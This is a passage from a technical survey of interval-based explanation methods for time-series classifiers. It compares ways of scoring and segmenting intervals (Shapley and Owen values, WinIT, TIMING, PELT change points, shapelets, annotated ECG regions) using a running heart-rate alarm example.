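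### Combining finished scores

Smoothing changes the scores least. Crabbé and van der Schaar gave Dynamask, their method of fitting a mask to the input, an optional penalty on jumps between neighbouring time steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_c(M) = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_{d=1}^{D} |m_{t+1,d} - m_{t,d}|$$

For the first alarm, a mask that keeps the heart rates at hours 5, 7 and 8 has four jumps, one at each edge of its two pieces. Adding hour 6 reduces the number of jumps to two without affecting the prediction. If the penalty on jumps is strong enough, the mask becomes one interval from hour 5 to hour 8, which includes the reading at hour 6 even though it did not contribute.

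Dynamask's published results give little evidence about whether smoothing helps. Crabbé and van der Schaar set the weight of the smoothing penalty to zero in three of their four experiments, including the one on clinical records. They used the penalty only on simulated data where a hidden state determines which of two channels matters at each step. The rarer state lasts 1.1 time steps on average under the transition probabilities they give, so the correct mask has many jumps, which the penalty discourages.

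Meng, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Implet*, extract intervals from scores that some other method has already computed. Their program reads the scores $w_t$ from left to right until it finds one above a threshold $\phi$. From that start $l$ it looks for the end $r$ with the highest value of

$$s(l,r) = \sum_{t=l}^{r}|w_t| + \lambda\,(r-l+1)$$

It keeps the interval if $s \geq \phi$ and continues searching from where the interval ends. The second term rewards length, so that a short gap with scores near zero doesn't split an interval. Meng and colleagues normalise the scores, set $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\phi = 1$, and allow lengths from three steps to half the series.

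In the published formula, every extra step adds at least $\lambda$, so the best end is always the furthest one allowed. Yet on a dataset with 24 time steps, where the limit is 12, the intervals were typically three steps long. The software presumably calculates something slightly different, perhaps by standardising the absolute scores so that weak steps get negative scores.

Meng and colleagues tested the intervals on 13 public datasets with two kinds of convolutional network. They replaced each interval with a smooth random curve and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from replacing a random interval of the same length. Replacing the extracted intervals nearly always caused the larger drop. Gradient scores worked better for forming intervals than scores from LIME or KernelSHAP, which were sparse and left fragments too scattered to join.

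The method did poorly on three datasets: the one with 24 time steps, one of earthquake records and one in which the evidence is in the frequencies. Meng and colleagues attribute the first result to their removal method, because a smooth curve changes little in so short an interval, and filling the intervals with the series' mean gave better results. On the earthquake records, results improved when they removed all the extracted intervals from a series at once. They explain that classifying these records correctly requires several events. Their networks, especially the larger one, also seemed able to infer the class from the remaining intervals. So whole intervals in real data can probably be redundant with each other, as $a$ and $b$ are.

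Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InteDisUX*, begin with many short intervals of equal length and merge neighbours. An interval's score is the sum of its cells' integrated gradients. In each round the algorithm tries every merger of two neighbours and calculates two gains:

- The discrimination gain is the increase in the average distance between consecutive intervals, so it favours intervals that differ from their neighbours.
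- The faithfulness gain is the increase in the damage done by the top-scored interval. To measure the damage, the algorithm reverses that interval in time and records how much the model's confidence in the true class falls.

The algorithm picks the merger with the largest discrimination gain among those for which neither gain is negative. It stops when no merger qualifies.

Averaged over five network architectures, InteDisUX had a higher faithfulness score than LIMESegment, a method that groups beforehand, on all 12 datasets. On a dataset of coffee samples, for example, it scored 0.578 against 0.348. But its merging step uses the same score as the evaluation, which gave it an advantage. Without the faithfulness condition, the merging method beat LIMESegment on 8 of the 12 datasets.

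Tran and colleagues see an advantage in adding two intervals' scores when the intervals merge, because nothing has to be recalculated. But adding the scores also means that merging can never reveal a joint effect. Tran and colleagues also argue that their method avoids giving useful intervals a score of zero, but their proof covers only inputs that equal the replacement values everywhere outside the interval, which is rarely true of a real series. In the steep version of the first alarm, for example, hour 8 gets nearly all the credit and the scores of hours 5 and 6 sum to about 0, although removing those two hours turns the alarm off.

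### How the choice of total changes the ranking

Software that combines finished scores also needs a formula for the total. Each invented interval below ranks first under one of four common formulas.

| Interval | Cell scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5, −0.5, 0.4, −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.5 | **1.7** |
| Q | 0.1 in each of eight steps | **0.8** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
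| R | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 | **0.3** | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| S | 0.7, −0.2, −0.2, 0 | 0.3 | 0.075 | **0.7** | 1.1 |

With integrated gradients or Shapley values, the sum of the scores in an interval is the interval's share of the total change in output. The mean is that share per time step, so it favours short intervals, and padding an interval with irrelevant steps lowers it. The maximum depends only on the highest-scoring cell, so it ranks an interval with one sharp event first and a long interval of weak evidence, such as Q, last.

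Interval P has large scores of opposite sign that sum to only 0.1. That may be correct, since an episode's net contribution is small if half of it raises a patient's predicted risk and the other half lowers it by about as much. But a reader who sees only the sum would conclude that the model hardly used the episode, even though changing either half could change the prediction considerably. Adding absolute values avoids the cancellation but loses the direction of the effect. It also lets noise build up. Fifty steps with scores alternating between 0.02 and −0.02 sum to 0, but their absolute values sum to 1. Reporting the positive and negative sums separately, 0.9 and −0.8 for P, avoids the cancellation and keeps the direction, but requires two numbers instead of one.

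A total also doesn't show how the scores are spread within an interval. Crabbé and van der Schaar compare two stretches of ten cells. One has three mask values of 0.9 and seven of 0, and the other has ten values of 0.5. Their measure of total importance, which adds up $-\ln(1-m)$ over each cell's mask value $m$, is about 6.9 for both. They need a second measure, the mask's entropy, to distinguish the two. It is 0.98 for the first stretch, where three readings stand out, and 6.93 for the second, where none do.

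### Intervals inside the calculation, single cells in the result

Some methods remove or hold whole intervals while they run but still return one score per cell. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, introduced one such method, WinIT, for models that update their prediction at every time step. Let $i_a^b$ be the change in the prediction at time $b$ when one channel loses all its readings from time $a$ to time $b$. WinIT scores the reading at $a$ by subtraction:

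$$I(a,b) = i_a^b - i_{a+1}^b, \qquad I(b,b) = i_b^b$$

Later readings may repeat the information in the reading at $a$, so both terms remove them. The difference between the terms isolates what the reading at $a$ adds. WinIT then averages $I(a,b)$ over the predictions made within a window of $N$ steps from $a$.

Take the first alarm with four high readings and its output at hour 8. Removing hours 5 to 8, 6 to 8 or 7 to 8 turns the alarm off, and removing hour 8 alone doesn't. Hour 7 therefore scores 1 and the others score 0. The individual scores look odd, but their total is right, because the intermediate terms cancel:

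$$\sum_{k=a}^{b} I(k,b) = i_a^b$$

For a single prediction, summing WinIT's scores over an interval that lasts until that prediction gives exactly the effect of removing the whole interval at once. If the interval ends earlier, the sum gives the effect of removing it when all later readings on the channel are already missing. This equality no longer holds after the final step, which averages scores over several predictions.

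Leung and colleagues removed the top-scored 5% of cells from intensive-care records, along with all later readings on the same channels. This lowered a mortality model's AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk, by 0.098 with WinIT's scores and by 0.068 with Dynamask's. These results have not held up well on newer models. *WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) compared 11 methods on five recent architectures and three datasets. WinIT came fifth on electricity data and eighth on traffic data, and Dynamask came last on all three datasets. Simply replacing single cells came second on all three, behind the paper's own method, which multiplies a cell's effect by the effect of its whole time step.

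TIMING, by Jang and colleagues, builds intervals into integrated gradients. It draws a random mask $M$ made of intervals, in which a 1 marks a cell that shrinks to zero and a 0 marks a cell that keeps its real value:

$$\mathrm{TIMING}_{t,d} = \mathbb{E}_M\!\left[x_{t,d}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\alpha\, M\odot X + (1-M)\odot X\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha \;\Big|\; M_{t,d}=1\right]$$

A cell's score is its average over the masks in which it shrinks. To save time, the software draws a new mask for each point along the path instead of integrating separately for every mask.

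The steep alarm has high readings of 118, 115, 121 and 116 at hours 5 to 8. Ordinary integrated gradients credits only hour 8, because it is the third to cross 110 as all the readings grow from zero. If hours 5 and 6 keep their real values and only hours 7 and 8 grow from zero, hour 7 becomes the third high reading and gets the credit. If hours 7 and 8 stay fixed instead, hour 5 gets it. Averaging over masks therefore spreads the credit among readings that can substitute for one another.

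However, Jang and colleagues prove that the scores no longer add up to the change in output. If the two masks just described were the only ones, hours 5 and 7 would each score 1, for a total of 2, although the output changes by only 1. One can still add TIMING's scores over an interval, but the sum is not the interval's share of the change in output.

On the intensive-care test, TIMING scored 0.366 and ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.342. Holding random single cells instead of intervals gave at most 0.354, so roughly half of the small improvement came from using intervals, but the spread of 0.021 is larger than either half. The gain varied widely between datasets. The score rose from 0.752 to 1.578 on boiler readings, but only from 0.405 to 0.409 on freezers' power use.

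### Switching whole intervals on and off

Grouping beforehand often uses LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near it. Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021), in *TS-MULE*, adapted LIME to forecasting models, with intervals as the pieces:

1. Divide the series into $G$ intervals.
2. Draw random lists $m$ of $G$ zeros and ones, and build a series $X_m$ for each list by replacing the intervals marked 0.
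3. Run the model on every $X_m$.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the lists, giving more weight to series close to the original.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_m \pi(m)\Big[f(X_m) - \beta_0 - \sum_{k=1}^{G}\beta_k m_k\Big]^2$$

where $\pi(m)$ is the weight, and the coefficient $\beta_k$ is interval $k$'s score. TS-MULE offers six ways to divide the series, none of which was best throughout.

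For the alarm with readings $a$, $b$ and $c$, suppose that LIME uses every combination once with equal weight. When the readings are scored as separate cells, $a$ and $b$ get 1/4 each and $c$ gets 3/4. When $\{a,b\}$ is scored as one interval, it and $c$ get 1/2 each. The interval's total happens to be 1/2 in both cases, but it scores lower than $c$ in the first case and the same as $c$ in the second. The size of the gap between summing and grouping therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as on the model.

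LIMESegment, a classifier explainer from 2022, places its boundaries where it detects that the series changes character. In the experiments of Tran and colleagues, it always produced three intervals. Three intervals have only eight on-off combinations, and LIMESegment always replaces a given interval with the same values, so most of its 100 samples were duplicates. The eight distinct outputs still contain everything one can learn about three intervals with fixed replacements, and they are enough to calculate exact Shapley values. Tran and colleagues object that the linear model has too little to learn from, but the real limitation is having only three intervals.

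Another of their objections applies to LIME more generally. On a dataset of pedestrian counts, the classifier put all the altered series they drew around one example in the same class as the original. With no differences in class to fit, the linear model gives every interval a score of zero.

Tran and colleagues also ran a nearly equal comparison of summing and grouping. They kept LIMESegment's three intervals but scored them by summing integrated gradients. The summed scores picked a more influential interval on 11 of the 12 datasets, and this version has no merging step that could have helped. The result doesn't show that summing is better in general, because one version uses gradients and the other a linear fit. The test also reverses an interval in time, whereas LIMESegment estimates the effect of replacing it.

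### Fewer players, fewer queries

Shapley methods have a stronger practical reason to group, because the cost of an exact calculation doubles with every player.

| Input | Players | Number | Outputs for exact values | Queries per sampled order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, 2 channels | Cells | 24 | 16,777,216 | 25 |
| 12 hours, 2 channels | Whole hours | 12 | 4,096 | 13 |
| 12 hours, 2 channels | Four-hour intervals on one channel | 6 | 64 | 7 |
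| 48 hours, 135 channels | Cells | 6,480 | $2^{6480}$ | 6,481 |
| 48 hours, 135 channels | Six-hour intervals across all channels | 8 | 256 | 9 |

For the intensive-care record, an exact calculation is infeasible with cells but takes 256 queries with eight intervals. Sampling the cells is possible but introduces sampling error.

For recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, *TimeSHAP* (2020) can treat each whole time step as one player, so that all channels of one hour enter or leave together. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends it to models that update their prediction at every step and explains each prediction by the steps up to that time.

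Whole time steps are still too many players in a long sequence. Since recurrent networks seldom retain much from the distant past, TimeSHAP lumps the oldest steps into a single player. To find the cut, it splits the sequence into an older part $B$ and a newer part, and calculates exact Shapley values for these two players. With $N$ as the whole sequence, the older part's value is

$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(B)-v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(N)-v(N\setminus B)\big]$$

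which is the average of what the older part adds on its own and what it adds to everything else. It takes four outputs. If the older part meets a pruning criterion, TimeSHAP treats it as one unit from then on. Lumping $i$ of $l$ steps reduces the cost from the order of $2^l$ to the order of $2^{l-i}$. In a 48-hour stay with the first 36 hours lumped, 13 players remain, which means 8,192 combinations instead of 281 trillion.

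Lumping can change the other scores too. If $a$ and $b$ were old readings and $c$ a recent one, lumping $a$ with $b$ would lower $c$'s score from 2/3 to 1/2. The effect should be small when the old readings contribute little, which is the case the pruning is meant for.

TimeSHAP's only interval longer than one step is the group of old steps. Yeo and colleagues note that TimeSHAP groups time steps but still gives flat scores for single cells. WindowSHAP, SequenceSHAP and TSHAP apply Shapley values to windows or subsequences throughout the series.

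### Owen values

Scoring an interval as one player does not determine how to divide the score among its readings. The Owen value, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, gives both the interval's score and each reading's share in one calculation. It treats each reading as a player and each interval as a block of players, then averages each reading's effect over only those orders that keep every block together.

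In the example, the blocks are $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c\}$, and the first four rows of the table of orders qualify. Reading $a$ switches the alarm on in one of these rows, reading $b$ does so in one, and reading $c$ does so in two, so the Owen values are 1/4 for $a$, 1/4 for $b$ and 1/2 for $c$.

| Calculation | $a$ | $b$ | $\{a,b\}$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of cells, summed afterwards | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
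| $\{a,b\}$ as one player | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Owen values | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With Owen values, adding up the scores within an interval gives the same total as scoring the interval as one unit, provided that the interval is one of the blocks. This is true for every model and every such choice of blocks. The blocks are added in random order, but each block is added in an unbroken run, so the changes in output during that run add up to the change from adding the whole block at once.

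The extra detail takes more queries than grouping alone but far fewer than cell-level Shapley values. With 24 cells in six blocks of four, the calculation needs only combinations where at most one block is partly present. There are 64 with no partial block and $6 \times 14 \times 32 = 2{,}688$ with one, or 2,752 in total, compared with 16.8 million for cell-level Shapley values.

### Matching the calculation to the question

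Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summing scores afterwards, because it takes longer and the sums are not, in general, Shapley values of the game in which the groups are the players. Their argument is persuasive when the question is which of several episodes contributed most. If a clinician thinks of a fast heart rate and a drop in blood pressure as two events, the share given to each should not depend on how many readings the monitor took during it.

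One advantage of summing is that an interval's total doesn't depend on how someone divides the rest of the series. Suppose that $c$ consists of two readings, both of which the alarm needs. Scored as one player, $\{a,b\}$ gets 1/2 if those two readings form one interval and 1/3 if they are separate players, although nothing about $a$, $b$ or the alarm has changed. The sum of cell-level Shapley values for $\{a,b\}$ is 1/6 in both cases. This is useful in a display that lets people zoom in and out, because the scores of two halves always add up to the score of the whole. Owen values also add up within a block, but like the grouped scores, they depend on how the rest of the series is divided.

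Some questions require neither calculation. A nurse who suspects that the heart-rate sensor slipped during both hours wants to know whether the alarm would have fired without those readings. It would not have, and occluding the whole interval shows this directly with a score of 1. The scores of 1/3 and 1/2 instead divide credit between the interval and $c$. To decide which single reading to check first, the nurse needs Shapley or Owen values for individual cells.

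Grouping beforehand also relies on boundaries chosen without seeing any scores. If a boundary falls between $a$ and $b$, they end up in different intervals, each with neighbours that don't affect the alarm. The two intervals then get 1/6 each and $c$ gets 2/3, the same scores as without grouping.

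## Where an interval should begin and end

A division of the series can fail because its intervals are too long or too short. If one interval covers all twelve hours of the running example, it gets the whole score of 1, and the nurse can't learn from it when the heart rate mattered. If every hour is its own interval, the scores are the same as the single-step scores. A good division keeps readings that act together in one interval and leaves out readings that contribute nothing.

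Suppose the boundary between two neighbouring intervals falls somewhere within hours 5 to 8, where the alarm needs three high readings. The table gives the two intervals' Shapley values for the patient with three high readings and the patient with four.

| Boundary | Three high readings: earlier and later interval | Four high readings: earlier and later interval |
|---|---|---|
| After hour 5 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 1 |
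| After hour 6 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| After hour 7 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 |

Suppose there are four high readings and a boundary after hour 5 puts three of them in the later interval, enough to set off the alarm. The earlier interval scores 0, although its reading of 118 is higher than two of the other three. For the same patient and model, moving the boundary one hour later raises the earlier interval's score to 1/2, and moving it another hour raises the score to 1.

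### Equal lengths

The simplest division cuts the series into $n$ intervals whose lengths differ by at most one time step. In the example, three four-hour intervals happen to fit the alarm exactly, while four three-hour intervals put a boundary after hour 6. If the monitor had started one hour later, the four-hour intervals would run from hour 2 to 5 and from hour 6 to 9, and the patient with four high readings would get a score of 0 for the interval that ends at hour 5.

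Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) object in *SHAPEX* that intervals of equal length split meaningful patterns and merge unrelated ones. But these intervals take no computation to choose, and their boundaries are the same for every series, so an analyst can average an interval's score over many patients.

### Change points in the signal

Another option is to cut where the signal itself changes. Skandali (2026), in *From Local to Global Explainability in Time Series Classification*, uses an algorithm called PELT (pruned exact linear time), which looks for the $m$ boundaries that minimise

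$$\sum_{k=1}^{m+1} C(\text{interval } k) + \beta m$$

The cost $C$ is low when an interval is uniform. A common choice for $C$ is the sum of squared distances from the interval's mean. The penalty $\beta$ is added for each boundary, because without it the best division would give every time step its own interval.

PELT works through the series from left to right:

1. For each time step $s$, find the lowest cost $F(s)$ of dividing steps 1 to $s$. If the last boundary comes after step $t$, the cost is $F(t) + C(t+1,\dots,s) + \beta$, so try the possible values of $t$ and keep the cheapest. The starting value is $F(0) = -\beta$.
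2. Drop any $t$ for which $F(t) + C(t+1,\dots,s)$ is already at least $F(s)$. With squared distances, such a $t$ can never again be the best last boundary.
3. At the end of the series, trace the best boundaries backwards.

In the first patient's heart rates, with $\beta = 200$, hours 1 to 4 are nearly flat, so $F(4) = 50$. At hour 5 the heart rate jumps to 118. Keeping hours 1 to 5 together gives a total of 921, but a boundary after hour 4 gives a total of only $50 + 0 + 200 = 250$. The second step then drops every candidate earlier than hour 4, and PELT never tries them again. This pruning is why the running time can grow in proportion to the length of the series rather than its square. At hour 12 the best last boundary is after hour 8, and the best one before that is after hour 4.

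The result depends on the penalty:

| Penalty $\beta$ | Intervals (hours) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 1–4, 5, 6, 7–8, 9, 10–12 |
| 200 | 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 |
| 950 | 1–4, 5–12 |
| 1,000 | 1–12 |

Binary segmentation, a simpler alternative, makes the single cut that lowers the total cost most. It then repeats this within the resulting pieces until it reaches the number of boundaries the user set. Here the first cut comes after hour 4 and lowers the squared error from 2,204 to 1,216. The second comes after hour 8 and lowers it to 334. Binary segmentation never moves a cut once it is made, so an early cut can end up badly placed on other series.

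Skandali prefers PELT because the user doesn't have to choose the number of boundaries, although the penalty controls that number indirectly. With a standard penalty that grows with the logarithm of the series length, PELT often made too few cuts. It divided earthquake recordings of 512 time steps into 2.55 intervals on average. Skandali therefore used a smaller penalty to divide every interval above a length limit again, which raised the average to 39.7 intervals after three rounds. A faithfulness score, which measures how the prediction responds when the top-ranked 10% of time steps are set to zero, rose from 0.049 to 0.300. But on the Strawberry dataset, the same procedure lowered the score from 0.336 to 0.204. Skandali attributes such drops to finer cuts, which can split a predictive stretch into weaker parts.

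### Eight methods compared

*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* tested whether it is worth searching for boundaries at all. It compared eight methods:

| Method | Where it puts boundaries |
|---|---|
| Equal lengths | At regular distances |
| Binary segmentation | At the best single cut, then the next best |
| Bottom-up | Wherever boundaries remain after merging many short intervals |
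| Kernel change-point detection | Where the mean of a transformed signal shifts |
| Greedy Gaussian | Where separate Gaussian distributions fit better than one |
| Information gain | Where a cut reduces entropy most |
| ClaSP | Where a classifier can best tell the two sides apart |
| NNSegment | Where neighbouring windows resemble different parts of the series |

The five datasets covered hand movements, accelerometer gestures, eye movements, a weightlifting exercise and the brightness of stars, with between 150 and 4,767 time steps and up to eight channels. The four classifiers were a convolutional network (ResNet), a random forest, and two fast methods, MiniRocket and QUANT. Each interval's score was a sampled Shapley value, calculated by replacing intervals with zeros or the average training series. One test of the explanations corrupted time steps in order of their scores, using noise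 or averages. The other swapped in values from a typical series of another class.

For most combinations of dataset and classifier, the results hardly varied with the method or the replacement. Dividing the series into equal lengths usually worked as well as the other methods or better, without added computation. With MiniRocket, however, the replacement mattered on the hand movements and the weightlifting exercise. In the test that swaps in another class, the average series did better than zeros on both datasets. In the corruption test, zeros did better on the hand movements, and the results on the exercise were mixed.

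The clearest exception for boundaries was ResNet on the star data from NASA's Kepler telescope. Binary segmentation, information gain and greedy Gaussian cut these series into some very long and some very short intervals. The evaluation measured this unevenness with the entropy of the interval lengths, which is highest when all the lengths are equal. If entropy is scaled so that four equal intervals score 1, the score falls to 0.29 when one interval covers 91% of the series and the other three cover 3% each.

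Whether uneven cuts helped depended on the test. The three methods did worse than the others when zeros replaced missing intervals and the test used random noise. They did better when the test filled in the series' overall mean, especially if the average series also replaced missing intervals. According to the evaluation, this is because the mean of a very short interval can be far from the overall mean, so filling in the overall mean changes the interval a lot. Most methods differed little on the test that swaps in another class. The corruption test was designed for networks trained on noisy data, but the evaluation skipped that training, which may have made the results less stable. The Kepler result therefore shows that uneven cuts can change an explanation's measured quality, but not whether they make the explanation better or worse.

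The methods often produced similar divisions on the other datasets, so their tied scores are unsurprising. The ties support equal lengths as a default, but they are weak evidence that the position of a boundary doesn't matter.

### How many intervals

The same evaluation concludes that the number of intervals matters more than the method, but its experiments vary the method and not the number. Better evidence comes from Skandali, who varied the window length in TSHAP, a method that slides a fixed-length window along the series. The table compares TSHAP's faithfulness scores with those of PELT after three rounds of recutting.

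| Dataset | Window 1% of series | 5% | 10% | 20% | PELT, recut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | −0.024 | 0.269 | **0.339** | 0.225 | 0.153 |
| ECG200 | 0.121 | **0.153** | 0.114 | 0.094 | 0.142 |
| Chinatown | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0.179 | −0.018 | **0.231** |
| GunPointMaleVersusFemale | **0.277** | 0.231 | 0.178 | 0.026 | 0.253 |
| Strawberry | 0.046 | 0.298 | 0.345 | **0.423** | 0.204 |

(The Chinatown series are so short that the first three windows all cover two time steps.)

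The best window length beat PELT on four of the five datasets, but the best length ranged from 1% to 20% of the series, and picking it afterwards from the test results gives the windows an unfair advantage. When Skandali kept the windows at 10%, PELT with recutting beat both versions of TSHAP on 13 of 16 datasets. So a fixed length can work very well if one knows which length to use, and change points are a reasonable substitute when one doesn't. Kim and Park, however, found that the minimum interval length made little difference to their method on one dataset.

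### Recurring shapes

A change point marks a change in the signal, even if that change doesn't help to distinguish the classes. ShapeX, a method by Huang and colleagues, looks instead for shapelets, short patterns typical of the data. It learns a small set of them in a separate training phase, which rewards patterns that help to predict the class labels, resemble real stretches of the data and differ from one another.

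To divide a new series, ShapeX slides each shapelet along it and computes a similarity $I_{t,n}$ between shapelet $n$ and the stretch around time step $t$. It turns the similarities at each step into shares that add up to 1:

$$A_{t,n} = \frac{e^{I_{t,n}}}{\sum_m e^{I_{t,m}}}$$

The time steps where $A_{t,n}$ exceeds a threshold $\Omega$ become the interval for shapelet $n$, and ShapeX computes a Shapley value for it.

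Suppose one shapelet is a hump, and its shares at hours 4 to 9 are 0.2, 0.7, 0.55, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 selects hours 5 to 8. Lowering it to 0.3 adds hour 9. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 removes hour 6 and leaves two pieces, which ShapeX still adds and removes together as one player. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold and the number and length of the shapelets may need tuning for each dataset.

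In one reported test on two real datasets, equal-length intervals did worse than shapelet intervals. The test disturbed the lowest-ranked time steps and measured how well the classifier still performed. This result contradicts the general success of equal lengths, although the comparison of eight methods didn't include shapelets. On ECG data, ShapeX scored 0.723 for the area under the precision-recall curve, and the best competitor scored 0.660. The correct answer in that test was the QRS complex, so the score measures agreement with cardiology, not directly with the classifier. ShapeX also learns its shapelets from the class labels, not the classifier's outputs, so it would propose the same intervals for a classifier that relied on something unusual, and only their Shapley values would differ.

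The same shape can also mean different things in different series. A spike in heart rate may be normal during exercise and worrying at rest. Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026), in *CoLaX*, therefore adjust the shares to the context before they apply the threshold:

$$A^{\text{ctx}}_{t,k} = w_k\, A_{t,k}\,(1 + \alpha c_t)$$

The weight $w_k$ measures how relevant shape $k$ is in this particular series, and $c_t$ measures how clearly the surroundings of time step $t$ match a known type of context. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the context adjustment. With a threshold of 0.5, a share of 0.4 would fall short, but $w_k = 0.9$ and $\alpha c_t = 0.5$ raise it to 0.54, so the time step joins the interval. On synthetic data where the relevance of identical shapes depends on context, Zhang and colleagues improved the area under the precision-recall curve by 30% on average over the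 strongest competitor.

### Regions with names

In some fields, experts have already divided the signal. Cardiologists split a heartbeat into the P wave, when the upper chambers of the heart activate, the QRS complex, when the lower chambers activate, and the T wave, when the lower chambers recover. If the patient in the running example had received a drug that acts for four hours just after hour 4, a clinician might cut after hours 4 and 8 without looking at the heart rate.

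Menadjiev and colleagues compared annotated regions with regions their software found. They measured faithfulness as the rank correlation between a region's importance and the model's response when a generator replaces that region with new, plausible signal.

| Data | Annotated regions | Discovered regions |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats from two ECG databases | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| Heartbeats from LUDB, another ECG database | 0.657 | 0.485 |
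| Synthetic series | 0.872 | 0.774 |
| Synthetic series with extra patient-like variables | 0.921 | 0.850 |

Annotated regions performed best on all four, though the LUDB result comes from only 20 examples. On both kinds of heart data, they also performed best when the test spliced in replacement signal that was not designed to be plausible.

A named region may still contain little of the model's evidence. When Menadjiev and colleagues scored the patient's age and sex alongside the regions of the LUDB heartbeats, age ranked first in 62.5% of cases and the QRS complex in only 33%. This doesn't make the annotated boundaries wrong, because a Shapley calculation can give a named region a score of zero. An explanation can therefore use the cardiologist's boundaries without assuming the cardiologist's conclusion.

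### Why the findings differ

One study compared equal-length intervals with intervals chosen by algorithms and found equal lengths good enough. The other compared regions annotated by experts with intervals chosen by algorithms, and the experts' regions did well. These findings seem to conflict, but the studies made different comparisons, and neither found that an algorithm's boundaries were clearly the best choice.

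The data also differ, because the comparison of eight methods included no ECGs. Every normal heartbeat has the same landmarks in the same order, and cardiologists know where each wave starts, but a star's brightness or a hand gesture has no comparable set of named parts.

The replacement values probably matter even more. Menadjiev and colleagues also tested WindowSHAP, with windows of equal length, on the data from two ECG databases. When the test used generated replacements, their method with annotated regions scored 0.828 and WindowSHAP scored 0.625. When it used spliced replacements, WindowSHAP scored higher, 0.506 to 0.374. The two methods differ in more than their boundaries, but the reversal is consistent with an evaluation in which intervals of equal length did well and all the replacements were simple.

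Boundaries also affect how well a generator can fill the gap between them. It continues the signal from both edges, which is difficult if an edge lies in the middle of a steep wave. On the heartbeats, the generator assigned the real signal a log-density of −12.4 with annotated regions and −67.0 with discovered ones (higher is better). Part of the advantage of annotated regions may therefore come from better replacements and not from a better match with the evidence the model uses.

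Finally, the studies measure different things. The comparison of eight methods spreads each interval's score over its time steps and then corrupts those steps, so a small shift in a boundary affects few steps. Menadjiev and colleagues rank whole regions. This may favour the annotated division, because a few regions with very different effects are easier to rank correctly than many similar ones.

### Following the signal or the model

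Suppose a different alarm fires when at least three heart rates from hours 7 to 10 are above 100. The first patient's readings of 121, 116 and 102 at hours 7 to 9 set it off. PELT never queries the model, so with $\beta = 200$ it still returns boundaries after hours 4 and 8. The second boundary separates hours 7 and 8 from hour 9, so hours 5 to 8 and hours 9 to 12 get 1/2 each. A method has to use the model to find hours 7 to 9.

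Menadjiev and colleagues tried this with a selector, a network that learns which parts of the input the classifier needs. Its boundaries often fell inside meaningful waves. On LUDB, the resulting explanations scored 0.34, the worst of all the divisions they tried. They then moved each boundary to the nearest clean cut point, which is a PELT change point or a place where the generator's information about the signal changes, and the score rose to 0.73 without any retraining. PELT alone scored 0.68. The adjusted selector also beat PELT on both kinds of synthetic data, but PELT stayed ahead on the other heartbeats, by 0.555 to 0.518. (These scores come from a separate run with less computation, so they are not comparable with those in the table of annotated and discovered regions.)

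The adjustment uses the model to find roughly where the evidence is, and the signal to place the exact edge. This combination seems the most promising, though it improved only slightly on PELT and gained more only over the selector's own poor starting point.

Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, describe a circular problem behind all these methods: one can't define a pattern without knowing where it starts and ends, or place its boundaries without knowing which pattern to look for. Their solution is a forecaster that predicts each reading from the earlier ones, with a mean $\mu_t$ and a variance $\sigma_t^2$. For one channel, the surprise at a reading is

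$$s_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log \sigma_t^2 + \frac{(x_t - \mu_t)^2}{\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

If the forecaster predicts a heart rate of 93 at hour 5 with a standard deviation of 4, an actual reading of 118 has a surprise of 20.9. With a standard deviation of 15, the same reading has a surprise of only 4.1. The software places a fixed number of boundaries where the total surprise is highest, while keeping every interval between 8 and 40 time steps long.

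The model that determines these boundaries is the forecaster, not the classifier. Abeywickrama and colleagues then train a new classifier on the intervals, so the method doesn't explain an existing one. Their results also suggest that the way an interval is described matters, as well as where it begins and ends. On a dataset of human activities, with the same boundaries, the classifier was right in 87.7% of cases when it used the forecaster's statistics for each interval and in 42.7% when it used the interval's raw shape.

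Whether to base boundaries on the signal or the model also depends on the use. An analyst comparing two classifiers needs the same intervals for both, so the boundaries can't be fitted to either one. When the aim is to find what a single classifier relies on, boundaries chosen without reference to it can split its evidence. Menadjiev and colleagues recommend annotated regions where they exist and the adjusted selector elsewhere. Someone who has neither can use intervals of equal length, but should try several lengths. In two of Skandali's examples, changing the number of boundaries moved LIMESegment's top-ranked interval to one that didn't overlap the original.

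## Searching for the intervals that matter

A method that divides the whole series first and scores the pieces afterwards depends heavily on where the boundaries fall. A search instead tries candidate intervals on the model, without dividing the series first, and reports only the few that score best. A channel with 48 hourly readings has 1,176 possible intervals and about 690,000 pairs of them, so a search needs a way to find good candidates without trying them all. It also needs an objective to score them by, and it can return different evidence for the same prediction under two sensible objectives.

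### Sufficient and necessary intervals

An interval is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when everything outside the interval is replaced. It is necessary if the prediction changes when only the interval is replaced. In the notation used for Shapley values, an interval $S$ is sufficient if $v(S)$ gives the same class as $v(N)$, and necessary if $v(N \setminus S)$ gives a different class.

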